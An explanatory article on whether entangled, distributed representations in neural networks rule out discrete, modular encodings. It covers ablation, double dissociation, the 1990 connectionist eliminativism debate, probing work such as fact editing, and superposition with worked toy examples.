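# Entangled Concepts in Neural Networks and Whether They Rule Out Discrete, Modular Encodings

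## What do "entangled", "discrete" and "modular" mean in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which are found by a training procedure rather than chosen by a programmer. Researchers who look inside a trained network usually find that it represents a concept (a topic, a fact, a property such as colour, a skill such as forming plurals) as a pattern over many neurons, each of which also takes part in many other concepts. Concepts represented this way are usually called "entangled". Some philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that a network therefore cannot hold a concept, belief or skill as a separate part that could be active or inactive on its own, or that an engineer could delete on its own. Whether that follows depends a lot on what "entangled" and "part" mean, and the literature uses both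 words loosely.

### Neurons, weights and directions

A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Activations change with the input, while the weights (or parameters) stay fixed after training.

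Training works by gradient descent. The training program repeatedly runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction would reduce the error. This procedure doesn't reserve a place for any concept, so if a concept ends up with its own place in the network, that is a by-product of reducing the error.

In a layer with 1,000 neurons, the activations on a given input are 1,000 numbers. They fix a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, in which each neuron is one axis. Most directions in this space run at an angle to the axes, and such a direction can represent a concept just as well as an axis can. The stronger the concept, the further the point lies along its direction. A later layer can calculate how far by multiplying each activation by a suitable weight and adding the results, which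 is what neurons already do. A set of directions spans a subspace, such as a line or a plane. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

How much the neuron axes matter depends on the layer. In some parts of a language model, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes affect the computation. Barez and colleagues say that such a space has a privileged basis. The residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to, has no operation that singles out its axes. If we rotated that whole space and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave as before, so there is little reason to expect a single axis to mean something by itself.

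### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the classic definitions of local and distributed representations. In a local representation, each entity has its own computing element. In a distributed representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

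Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, an informal note that shares its title with the 1986 chapter, lays out the options with coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Say there are four shapes and four colours, so sixteen coloured shapes. A purely local code spends sixteen neurons on them, one for "red circle", one for "red square" and so on. A compositional code gets by with eight, four for the shapes and four for the colours, and a red circle activates two of them. A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on/off units have sixteen possible patterns, but then no single neuron means anything in particular. (The dense code is an extreme case of superposition, the packing of more features into a layer than it has dimensions, where a feature is any property that the network itself represents, with or without a human name.)

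Whether the compositional code is entangled depends on the concept. "Red" has its own neuron, and deleting it would leave the shapes intact. "Red circle" has no neuron of its own, and the neurons that represent it also help represent red squares and blue circles. The local code has a neuron for "red circle" but none for "red". Olah points out that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, would still detect red in the local code. The probe only has to add up the activations of the four neurons for red things. A researcher can therefore decode a concept from a layer that has no separate part for it.

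Sharing neurons between concepts reduces the number needed, but it can lose track of which features belong together. If a red circle and a blue square appear together, the local code activates its neurons for "red circle" and "blue square". The compositional code activates its neurons for red, blue, circle and square, the same four it would activate for a blue circle and a red square.

Olah mentions one more sense of "distributed" but dismisses it as trivial, in which a code is a rotated version of one that nobody would call distributed. The rotation is geometrically trivial, but it matters a great deal when we ask whether a code has separate parts, because a rotated code looks thoroughly mixed to anyone who inspects it neuron by neuron.

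### Two mixed neurons, two separate concepts

Suppose a layer has just two neurons and has to represent two unrelated concepts, present in amounts a and b. It does so like this:

n₁ = (a + b)/√2

n₂ = (a − b)/√2

Both neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts, in this case a and b. Later layers can still recover a as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b as (n₁ − n₂)/√2.

If we delete n₁ by setting it to zero, the reading for a becomes (a − b)/2 and the reading for b becomes (b − a)/2. If both concepts are present at strength 1, both readings are zero. If only a is present, its reading drops to a half, and the reading for b, which is absent, becomes minus a half. Deleting n₂ is about as bad. Anyone who tested this layer one neuron at a time would report that the two concepts are inseparable.

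We can also delete a direction. The activation along (1, 1)/√2, the direction halfway between the two neuron axes, is exactly a. Subtracting this component leaves b/√2 on the first neuron and −b/√2 on the second, so the reading for a is now zero whatever a was, and the reading for b is still b. Deleting (1, −1)/√2 removes b and leaves a unchanged. Each concept therefore has its own part, which is a direction at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

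Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, make the same point with a working network. It takes two inputs, each true (1) or false (0), and should output "true" only if both are true. The weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees on the way to two hidden neurons. The network then adds the two activations, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero. To test whether the first hidden neuron holds the first input, one can run the network on "false, true" while setting that neuron to the value it has on "true, true". If the neuron held the first input, the output should flip to "true", but it stays "false" because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. If one undoes the rotation and makes the same swap on the first rotated coordinate, the output flips as it should. Geiger and colleagues call the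 negative result spurious because the choice of axes was arbitrary. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that many interventions on individual neurons are the special case in which the rotation changes nothing.

Both toy examples have as many dimensions as concepts, and the concepts' directions are at right angles. Real layers may not have these properties, so their concepts may be harder to separate.

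### What concepts can share

Shared neurons are the mildest form of entanglement, as the two-neuron layer shows. Entanglement is worse when the directions for two concepts overlap. If they meet at 60 degrees, deleting the first direction also removes part of the second concept, and a later layer that reads along the second direction gets only three quarters of the original signal.

Concepts can also share weights, which is distinct from any overlap in their activations. Hinton and colleagues stressed that an inactive pattern does not exist anywhere in the network. The connection strengths can recreate it, but each connection helps to store many patterns, so no memory has its own location. In their example, training a network on the fact that chimpanzees like onions changes the weights that carry the effects of the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern is similar, so the network also becomes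 more likely to indicate that gorillas like onions. They considered this a virtue because it is how the network generalises, but it also makes it harder to edit one fact without changing related ones.

The last kind of entanglement is in the data. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the activations for "cow" and "grass" will rise and fall together even in a network that represents them separately. To get around this, researchers use minimal pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one respect. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, re-rendered photographs in many painting styles, so that content and style varied independently. For language, they paired sentences with paraphrases, which keep the meaning, and with sentences that keep only the grammar. For example, they paired "Whales breathe through blowholes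 on their heads when surfacing" with a sentence about birds that communicate through songs in their throats when nesting.

### Where a separate part might be

A concept has a discrete encoding if it has its own identifiable state or part that can be active or inactive, or be removed, on its own. A network is modular if it divides into parts that serve different functions and can be disabled separately. A network can encode one concept discretely without being modular. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a modular network as one with distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and says that a network without such parts could not be taken apart.

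This leaves open where in a network to look for a discrete part. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings researchers give to "feature", from a single neuron to a node in a circuit, and attributes the inconsistency to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The most obvious candidate is a small set of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a set of nine neurons, spread over seven layers, for the English plural -s. A subspace is another candidate, as in the two-neuron layer.

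The part could also lie in the weights, either as a particular set of them, which somebody could list and delete, or as a parameter component. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. That vector can still be a sum of other vectors, and a parameter component is one of the vectors in such a sum. Several mechanisms could then contribute to every single weight, just as the activations in the two-neuron layer split into an a-part and a b-part although both neurons were mixed.

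A negative result in one of these places is weak evidence about the others. Saha and colleagues say that much of the literature conflates two claims, that individual neurons are not specialised and that the computation is not modular. They think the modules may be "rotated off the coordinate axes", and they look for them with progressively less constrained transformations of the space.

### Ablation

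To find out whether part of a network matters, researchers ablate it, meaning they remove or neutralise it, and see what stops working. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and ablated neurons selective for the financial sense of "bank". The model became worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions, but its predictions for sentences about river banks did not change.

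Barez and colleagues call a part of a network necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour. They call it sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own when the activations in the rest of the network come from a deliberately altered input.

The effect of neutralising a neuron depends a lot on the method. The simplest method is to set the neuron to zero, and a slightly gentler one is to set it to its average. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), both can push the network into states that never occur in normal use, so a failure may come from the unusual state rather than the loss of the neuron's function. A third method is to insert the value the neuron would have on a different input. This keeps each value realistic but gives the network wrong information, so it tends to do more damage. All three methods gave the same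 overall pattern on one 32-billion-parameter model.

The number of units ablated also matters. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the units in language models that seemed most relevant to grammar. Ablating the top 0.5% had an average effect of 5.34% on a grammar benchmark, against 0.97% for an equal number of random units. Ablating the top 5% had an effect of 15.17%, but ablating as many random units had an effect of 12.72%. The comparison with random units shows that the larger ablation is weaker evidence that the selected units matter specifically for grammar, even though its effect was larger.

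### Double dissociation

Even a well-controlled ablation can mislead if one function is more fragile than another. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem when studying brain injuries, and they addressed it by looking for double dissociations, which a difference in fragility can't explain. In a double dissociation, removing part 1 harms function A but not B, and removing part 2 harms B but not A.

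Saha and colleagues score this by taking the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy and subtracting the larger of the two unintended drops, with negative results set to zero. If the intended drops are 40 and 30 percentage points and the unintended drops are 5 and 10, the score is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The measure is strict because one imprecise ablation is enough to lower the score. In the two-neuron layer, deleting the two directions gives a perfect double dissociation, while deleting the two neurons gives none.

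A double dissociation does not prove that a network contains isolated modules, though. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that the psychologist David Plaut trained to get from written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the network's recurrent (looping) connections. Damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more, while damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more. The usual reasoning would infer a module for each kind of word, but the network had no such modules. The two kinds of word relied to different degrees on the same two sets of connections. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* produces apparent double dissociations even in a network with a single mechanism, as the tails of a bell curve of performance.

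Both objections are stronger against small relative differences and hand-picked cases than against a large effect that recurs on new data with almost no damage to other functions. Such a result shows that the two functions can be disabled separately, which is all that "modular" means here.

### Why a selective response is weaker evidence

Recording which neurons respond to a concept is much easier than ablating parts of the network, and many claims about specialised neurons are based on such recordings. But a neuron may respond to a concept even if nothing downstream depends on that response. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information an internal state carries from how the system uses it, and note that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format and still have no effect on behaviour.

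This happened with the "sentiment neuron", a well-known single unit that tracks whether a text is positive or negative. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) recounts that Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it in 2019, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that it had minimal impact on the network's ability to detect sentiment. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that ablating one neuron can mislead when others do the same job, but redundancy can't explain every result. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) removed neurons selective for the "agent" of a sentence, the one who does the action, then trained the models further and tested them on that role. Two small models got worse, by 2.9% and 1.9%, while two larger ones got better, by 1.9% and 14.4%. The further training could have let the models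 compensate, but a 14.4% gain is still hard to reconcile with the idea that those neurons held the model's knowledge of agents.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence directly by ablating Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons in 17 language models. When they ranked neurons by estimated causal importance, ablating the Chinese set harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English set clearly harmed English more than Chinese in only five, so only five models showed a full double dissociation. In nine of the models, they also ranked neurons by how strongly they fired, and each effect held in seven. Which language looked separable therefore depended partly on the ranking. *CRANE* (2026), another study of multilingual models, also objects to treating selectivity as functional importance.

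Wu and colleagues also tried to induce concepts instead of removing them. When they held the single neuron most selective for a concept at a fixed value, it only degraded the text. Adding a direction for "Paris" to the activations turned a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower, and the prose stayed fluent.

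## Why did philosophers argue that distributed encoding excludes discrete beliefs?

In the 1980s many psychologists began to model human memory and reasoning with neural networks, an approach known as connectionism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow for ordinary beliefs if the approach turned out to be right. They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs, in much the same way that there are no witches. Philosophers call this sort of conclusion eliminativism. In outline, the argument goes:

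1. Common sense treats each belief as a separate state that has a meaning and can cause other beliefs and actions.
2. Some networks contain no separate state or part that stands for any single proposition.
3. So nothing in those networks is a belief.
4. If human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim that if human memory works like these networks, people do not have beliefs. They did not try to show that memory does work this way, and they thought it was too early to tell. Anyone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can accept this conditional and conclude that the networks are bad models of the mind. Ramsey and colleagues expected critics of connectionism, such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, to like the argument for that reason. But the claim that some networks have no separate parts for propositions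 does not depend on any facts about people, and it can be tested on networks directly.

### What common sense says about beliefs

Beliefs, like desires, hopes and fears, are propositional attitudes, meaning stances towards claims that can be true or false. Ramsey and colleagues assumed that everyday talk about such states amounts to a rough theory of the mind, usually called folk psychology. According to them, this theory treats beliefs as functionally discrete (people can gain or lose them one at a time, and one can be in use while another is idle), semantically interpretable (each has a content, such as that dogs have fur) and causally active. They called this combination "propositional modularity". It requires a separate state for each proposition, but not a mind divided into large parts with different jobs.

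Ramsey and colleagues illustrated gaining and losing beliefs with Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. We have no trouble understanding this story, so common sense must allow people to lose a single belief. Ramsey and colleagues accepted that nobody could have this belief without many others about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that gaining it often brings others with it, such as the belief that the keys are not in the ignition. They claimed only that someone who already has the background beliefs can gain or lose this one.

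Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks that even this requirement is slightly too strong. In her version of the story, when Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. Beliefs probably come and go in small groups, so it would be unfair to require a network to lose one fact and keep everything that follows from it.

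The other main example concerns which beliefs cause a person to reach a conclusion. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief would be enough to show that the butler is lying. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, we ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Clouseau may have known for months that the hotel was closed and still not have used that belief this time.

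This standard is harder to meet than Henry's, because a belief must be able to stay inactive even when it is relevant to the question.

Older models of memory meet both standards easily. The psychologists Collins and Quillian described one such model, the "semantic network", in 1972. It is a labelled diagram, not a neural network, and each stored proposition is a node with links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing the rest. A search through the memory may also finish without reaching that node.

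### Which networks the argument covers

Ramsey and colleagues aimed their argument at neural networks that meet three conditions. First, the information is widely distributed over the weights and biases (a bias is a constant that a unit adds to its total). Second, the hidden units, which lie between input and output, are "subsymbolic", meaning that they have no natural reading as symbols for anything. Third, the network is meant as a psychological model, not as a description of the hardware on which some other psychological model runs. They did not object to networks in which the designer assigns a unit to each concept, where a strong connection from the "dog" unit to the "fur" unit can count as the stored proposition that dogs have fur.

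The argument needs the condition that neural networks are psychological models. A computer's circuits contain nothing that looks like a sentence, but a word processor running on them stores sentences. Similarly, if neural networks were only the mind's circuitry, beliefs could exist in the program running on it, and distributed encoding in the networks would not show whether people have beliefs. Experiments on a network cannot settle whether the condition holds, because it concerns what a theorist uses the network to explain.

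A bigger problem with "widely distributed" is that Ramsey and colleagues explained the phrase in a way that nearly assumes their conclusion. They said that in such networks it is not possible to isolate the representation of particular propositions in the units, weights and biases. If that is what "distributed" means, a distributed network has no separate parts for propositions by definition, and the open question is whether any trained network is distributed in that sense. If it only means that each proposition involves many weights and each weight serves many propositions, then many trained networks are distributed, but showing that they have no separate parts takes a further argument. For example, the two-neuron layer described earlier mixes two concepts in both of its neurons and still has a separate direction for each.

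### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to illustrate their claim. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input for each proposition is a string of 16 ones and zeros. The first eight digits stand for an animal and the last eight for something that animals may have, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on ten true propositions (such as "Fish have gills") and six false ones (such as "Fish have legs") until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

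Network A also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set, so it had done more than store a list of answers. The input code does not make cats more similar to dogs than to fish, since the codes for any two of the three animals have exactly two ones in common. The network must have learned that similarity from the training examples.

If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, Network A consists of 73 numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights into the output unit, and five biases. Many of these numbers contribute to every answer, and each one helps encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in a given answer.

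They then trained Network B in the same way, but with "Fish have eggs" as a seventeenth proposition. In a semantic network, one could point to the extra node that encodes this proposition. Networks A and B differ in many places, and according to Ramsey and colleagues, none of the differences corresponds to the added proposition.

Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others with slightly different training sets. Ramsey and his co-authors argued that these networks nevertheless share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that could appear in a scientific law. Common sense treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological category, but on this argument a connectionist would see them as a mixed collection. Ramsey later moved closer to his critics on this point and revised his view of what the paper should have said.

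The comparison between A and B is weak evidence. Training normally starts from random weights, so even two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions would usually differ in almost every weight. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, also changes many weights without changing any output. We should therefore expect widespread differences between A and B whether or not "Fish have eggs" has a discrete encoding in B. A more informative test would look for a change to the trained Network B's weights, however spread out, that removes "Fish have eggs" and leaves the other sixteen answers unchanged. Ramsey and colleagues did not report such a test.

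Network A is also a poor place to look for anything like Clouseau's inference, because it only takes in a proposition and outputs a verdict. Its task never involves drawing a conclusion that either of two stored propositions would support, so neither could be relevant but unused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports a related objection, that feed-forward networks (those without loops) are too weak to explain even short-term memory. If so, the absence of beliefs in them shows little about networks that could match human thought.

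Ramsey and colleagues answered such complaints by saying that they "win by default" if these networks are bad models of memory. In that case the "if" part of their thesis is false, which makes the whole conditional true. The logic is correct, but we learn nothing about beliefs or networks from a thesis that is true only for this reason.

### Three places a belief might be

Critics suggested several places where Network A might still keep separate beliefs, including in a hidden code. A word processor, for example, may scatter the pieces of each sentence in a text over distant memory addresses, so that a printout of the whole memory wouldn't make it obvious where any sentence was. Someone who understood the system could still erase one sentence and leave the others untouched. A trained network might store propositions in a similarly hidden way.

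Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they had no argument that came close to ruling out a hidden code, and that the discovery of one would seriously undermine their case. They replied only that the burden of proof was on the critic, who had to show that such a code was likely and not merely possible. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it means their claim about networks was provisional. Nobody had found separate parts or looked very hard for them. Researchers have since searched for hidden codes in both the activations and the weights of much larger networks.

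A second suggestion was that each belief is a pattern of activation. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, which define a point in a four-dimensional space. Each proposition has its own point, so each point could be a belief. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, including when you weren't thinking about it. An activation pattern lasts only while the network processes the relevant input. A network also has at most one pattern at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs at once.

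This argument counts against treating activation patterns as long-standing beliefs. It is weaker against treating them as thoughts someone is having at the moment, and Egan sees no reason why one account should have to cover both. The point that a network has only one activation pattern at a time is also weaker than it seems, because a single pattern can be the sum of several separate components, as in the two-neuron layer.

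The third suggestion was that a belief is a disposition, the network's tendency to produce a certain pattern when it gets a certain input. Dispositions do last, just as a sugar cube is soluble even when it is dry. But Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions are not separate from each other, because the same weights produce all of them. Ramsey and colleagues therefore saw no way to say that the disposition concerning the hotel contributed to Clouseau's conclusion while the one concerning the train did not.

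The argument rests mostly on this last reply, which assumes that if two dispositions depend on the same weights, neither can be active without the other. Ramsey and colleagues did not test this substantial assumption.

Taken together, the replies tell us fairly precisely what a hidden discrete code would have to be like. For each item that the network is supposed to store separately, a researcher would have to find a part that:

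- has an identifiable content, in a network whose weights came from training and not from a designer's plan;
- persists while the network is processing something else;
- is active on some occasions and inactive on others;
- can be removed without damage to the other items, apart from those that depend on it.

The part of a network that encodes a belief may be spread over every weight, because the word-processor example allows scattered storage. The Clouseau example adds a stricter condition on activity, that the part sometimes stays inactive even when it is relevant. The 1990 argument is about whole propositions, so a separate part for a topic or a skill would not refute it directly, though it would refute the general inference that a network with shared weights has no separate parts.

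### Can shared weights hold separate items?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenged that inference. On their reading, Ramsey and colleagues assume that whenever the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Forster and Saidel presented a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

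The assumption fails even for a single output unit with two inputs. Let one question, P, be the input (1, 1), and let another question, Q, be the input (1, −1). The unit should output s in answer to P and t in answer to Q. These weights do the job:

w₁ = (s + t)/2

w₂ = (s − t)/2

On P the output is w₁ + w₂ = s, and on Q it is w₁ − w₂ = t. Both weights are used for both questions, and each helps to store both answers. The answer to P is stored as s/2 in each weight. On Q these two contributions cancel (s/2 − s/2 = 0), so the stored answer to P has no effect on the output. If we subtract s/2 from both weights, the output on P becomes zero and the output on Q is still t, so one answer can be removed without the other even though they share both weights.

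This case is easy because it has as many weights as answers and its input patterns are at right angles. Network A has to pass everything through four hidden units, where the same cancellation isn't guaranteed. The example shows that shared weights don't rule out separate items, but not that trained networks have them.

Ramsey replied that the causally discrete features of Forster and Saidel's network are not truly distributed, and that its distributed features are not really discrete. One could similarly object that the two-input unit contains only two numbers, and that the "part" storing the answer to P exists only on paper, since any number can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways. But only one of those ways predicts what happens on both questions when we subtract a part. If a proposed part keeps passing that kind of test on cases not used to find it, it is hard to see what else "really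 discrete" could require.

Whether or not Ramsey's rejoinder was fair to that particular network, it doesn't hold in general. As the arithmetic shows, a belief can be spread over many weights and still be separately removable. If we define a distributed code as one with no separable parts, counterexamples become impossible, but we would still have to ask whether trained networks are distributed in that sense.

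### Did common sense ever require separate parts?

Other critics disputed the claim about common sense rather than the claim about networks. Egan accepts that many distributed networks have no discrete, identifiable substructures that stand for single propositions, but she denies this shows that the representation of a proposition has no effects. That would follow only if a representation had to be a discrete substructure to cause anything. Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument for this, and a pattern over many units can be a cause.

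Her analogy is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which molecular genetics treats as a distinct item with a distinct effect. The complex of chemical structures that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry, but nobody concludes from this that the gene doesn't cause the disease. A belief could likewise be a distinct cause in psychology without being a distinct part of a network.

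Egan also points out that people attribute beliefs to each other very successfully without any opinion about how beliefs work inside the head. Children have the concepts of belief and desire by the age of six or seven, and there is no evidence that they have views on cognitive architecture. On her account, people ordinarily take beliefs to be inner states with typical causes and effects, without assuming anything about how brains or networks realise them. Only something like the discovery that Martians move our bodies by remote control would prove this view wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Daniel Dennett and John Heil also objected that folk psychology requires much less discrete structure than Ramsey and colleagues had supposed.

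Corbi (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, argues that beliefs, as we ordinarily understand them, are only moderately discrete, and that networks can be moderately discrete too. He agrees that one belief can cause an action while another, equally suitable belief does not. But he holds that a belief explains an action only against a large background of skills, desires and other beliefs, and that if this background changed enough, the belief's content and effects would change too. However, his account of how a network could hold a belief that plays no part in causing a given action assumes that we already know which features of the connections encode which representation. Ramsey and colleagues said nobody had found that kind of code.

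The philosopher Andy Clark tried to explain which beliefs cause an action without relying on a code. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash dials 999. They wouldn't have called without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have called without the belief that cats have fur. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reached his conclusion because of his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion anyway. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Ablation has the same weakness when several parts can do the same job.

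Egan grants that the networks have no discrete parts for beliefs, but defends the existence of beliefs by arguing that common sense doesn't require such parts. This reply doesn't help someone who wants to delete a single fact or skill from a network.

The 1990 argument has one more step, from "common sense is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concluded that those planets didn't exist. Chemists did conclude that phlogiston, the substance that burning was once supposed to release, didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that deciding which case a new theory resembles is a judgement call. Stich soon came to think that eliminativism is probably neither true nor false, because nothing fixes what a word like "belief" refers to once the theory behind it turns out to be seriously mistaken.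 Philosophers still disagree about what eliminativism claims. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, argues against Ramsey that it was always mainly a view about how science should revise or retire psychological concepts, and only secondarily about what exists. These disagreements about eliminativism don't affect whether a network has separate parts.

### Reading beliefs off a network's mechanisms

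In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) treats beliefs in networks as a practical problem. He wants researchers to work out an AI system's propositional attitudes from its internal mechanisms, and ideally to build a "thought logging" system that records them over time. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

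He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is a war.

Chalmers places attitudes that are active at a given moment in the activations, and long-standing ones in the weights. He holds that a connectionist system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and cites the 1990 paper as a dissenting view. But his standard is deliberately loose. His "generalized" attitudes don't require a mind, and even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. A network could have beliefs by that standard without passing the test for a discrete code, so a successful thought log would not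 by itself show that the network stores its beliefs separately.

Some of the experiments he reviews do bear on the test. Meng and colleagues traced which activations in GPT-J, a language model, lead it to answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. As expected, the activations for the last piece of the prompt, in the last layer before the output, mattered most, followed by certain activations in a middle layer. Researchers can adjust that middle layer's weights so that the model answers "Rome", and the edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

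As in Henry's case, one stored item changed and some of its consequences changed with it. But the edit is fragile. Chalmers notes that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" doesn't produce "The Eiffel Tower". The researchers may have changed a one-way association between phrases rather than a belief.

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and decoded from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they altered the activations to turn a black tile into a white one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. The decoded state therefore had identifiable content and affected behaviour, whereas Ramsey and colleagues could find no such state in Network A. But the Othello state was in the activations during a game, so it doesn't show how the weights store lasting information.

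Feng and colleagues used three probes to decode whole propositions, such as "Greg lives in Italy". One probe picks out names, another picks out countries, and the third detects which name goes with which country. The third probe relies on a "binding subspace", in which the vectors for a matching name and country have the same values. This is one way to avoid the problem of the red circle and the blue square.

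If networks generally represent propositions in this way, we shouldn't expect each proposition to have its own part of the network. Chalmers expects propositions to be combinations of concepts, and thinks it is "out of the question" that every proposition has its own feature in a list decoded from the activations. A network could then fail the 1990 test for "dogs have fur" and still pass it for "dog" and "fur".

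## Why do networks store more concepts than they have neurons?

A language model has to deal with far more people, places, words and topics than any of its layers has neurons. A layer with 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If there are 1,001 features to represent, the layer must either leave one out or use superposition, in which some directions overlap. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes superposition as a subtype of distributed representation and traces the modern idea to early work on embeddings, such as the vectors that represent words.

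When two features have overlapping directions, a later layer that reads along one direction also picks up part of the other feature whenever that feature is active. This unwanted contribution is called interference. A network can often work well despite it because most features are absent most of the time. For example, few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King, so the feature that represents him will rarely interfere with features whose directions overlap with its own.

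### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and has to represent whether a text is in French, whether it mentions chess and whether it mentions rain. We can point the three directions 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

chess = (−1/2, √3/2)

rain = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The dot product of any two of these is −1/2. If only "French" is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, the function that turns negative numbers into zero, changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct strengths of the three features. This works for any of the three features, at any strength, as long as only one is active.

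If "French" and "chess" are both active at strength 1, the activations are (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, but the readings for "French" and "chess" remain 1/2 instead of 1. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions cancel and the activations are zero, the same as when none is active.

This happens less often when the features are rarer. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If the layer instead dropped one feature and gave the other two a dimension each, it would be wrong about the dropped feature on 1% of inputs. If features are either 0 or 1 and each is active less than a third of the time, the 120-degree arrangement has a smaller average squared error than dropping one feature and always guessing its average.

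The ReLU is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), works through a smaller case in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variation in each. The best linear readout never accounts for more than half of it.

Some of the errors come from the readout, not the layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red and a salmon pink then have identical coordinates, so no readout could tell them apart. But if at most two of the three primaries are present, the coordinates determine the colour uniquely. In our example, a readout designed to use this limit could correct the two readings of 0.5.

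Deleting a feature is harder than in the two-neuron layer, where the directions were at right angles. If we remove everything along the "French" direction, a text that only mentions chess also loses a quarter of its chess reading. We can avoid this by reading "French" with the ReLU and subtracting only that amount of its direction. On the chess text, the "French" reading is zero, so we subtract nothing. We can therefore remove any of the three features without affecting the other two, even though their directions overlap, as long as they occur one at a time.

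### When training produces superposition

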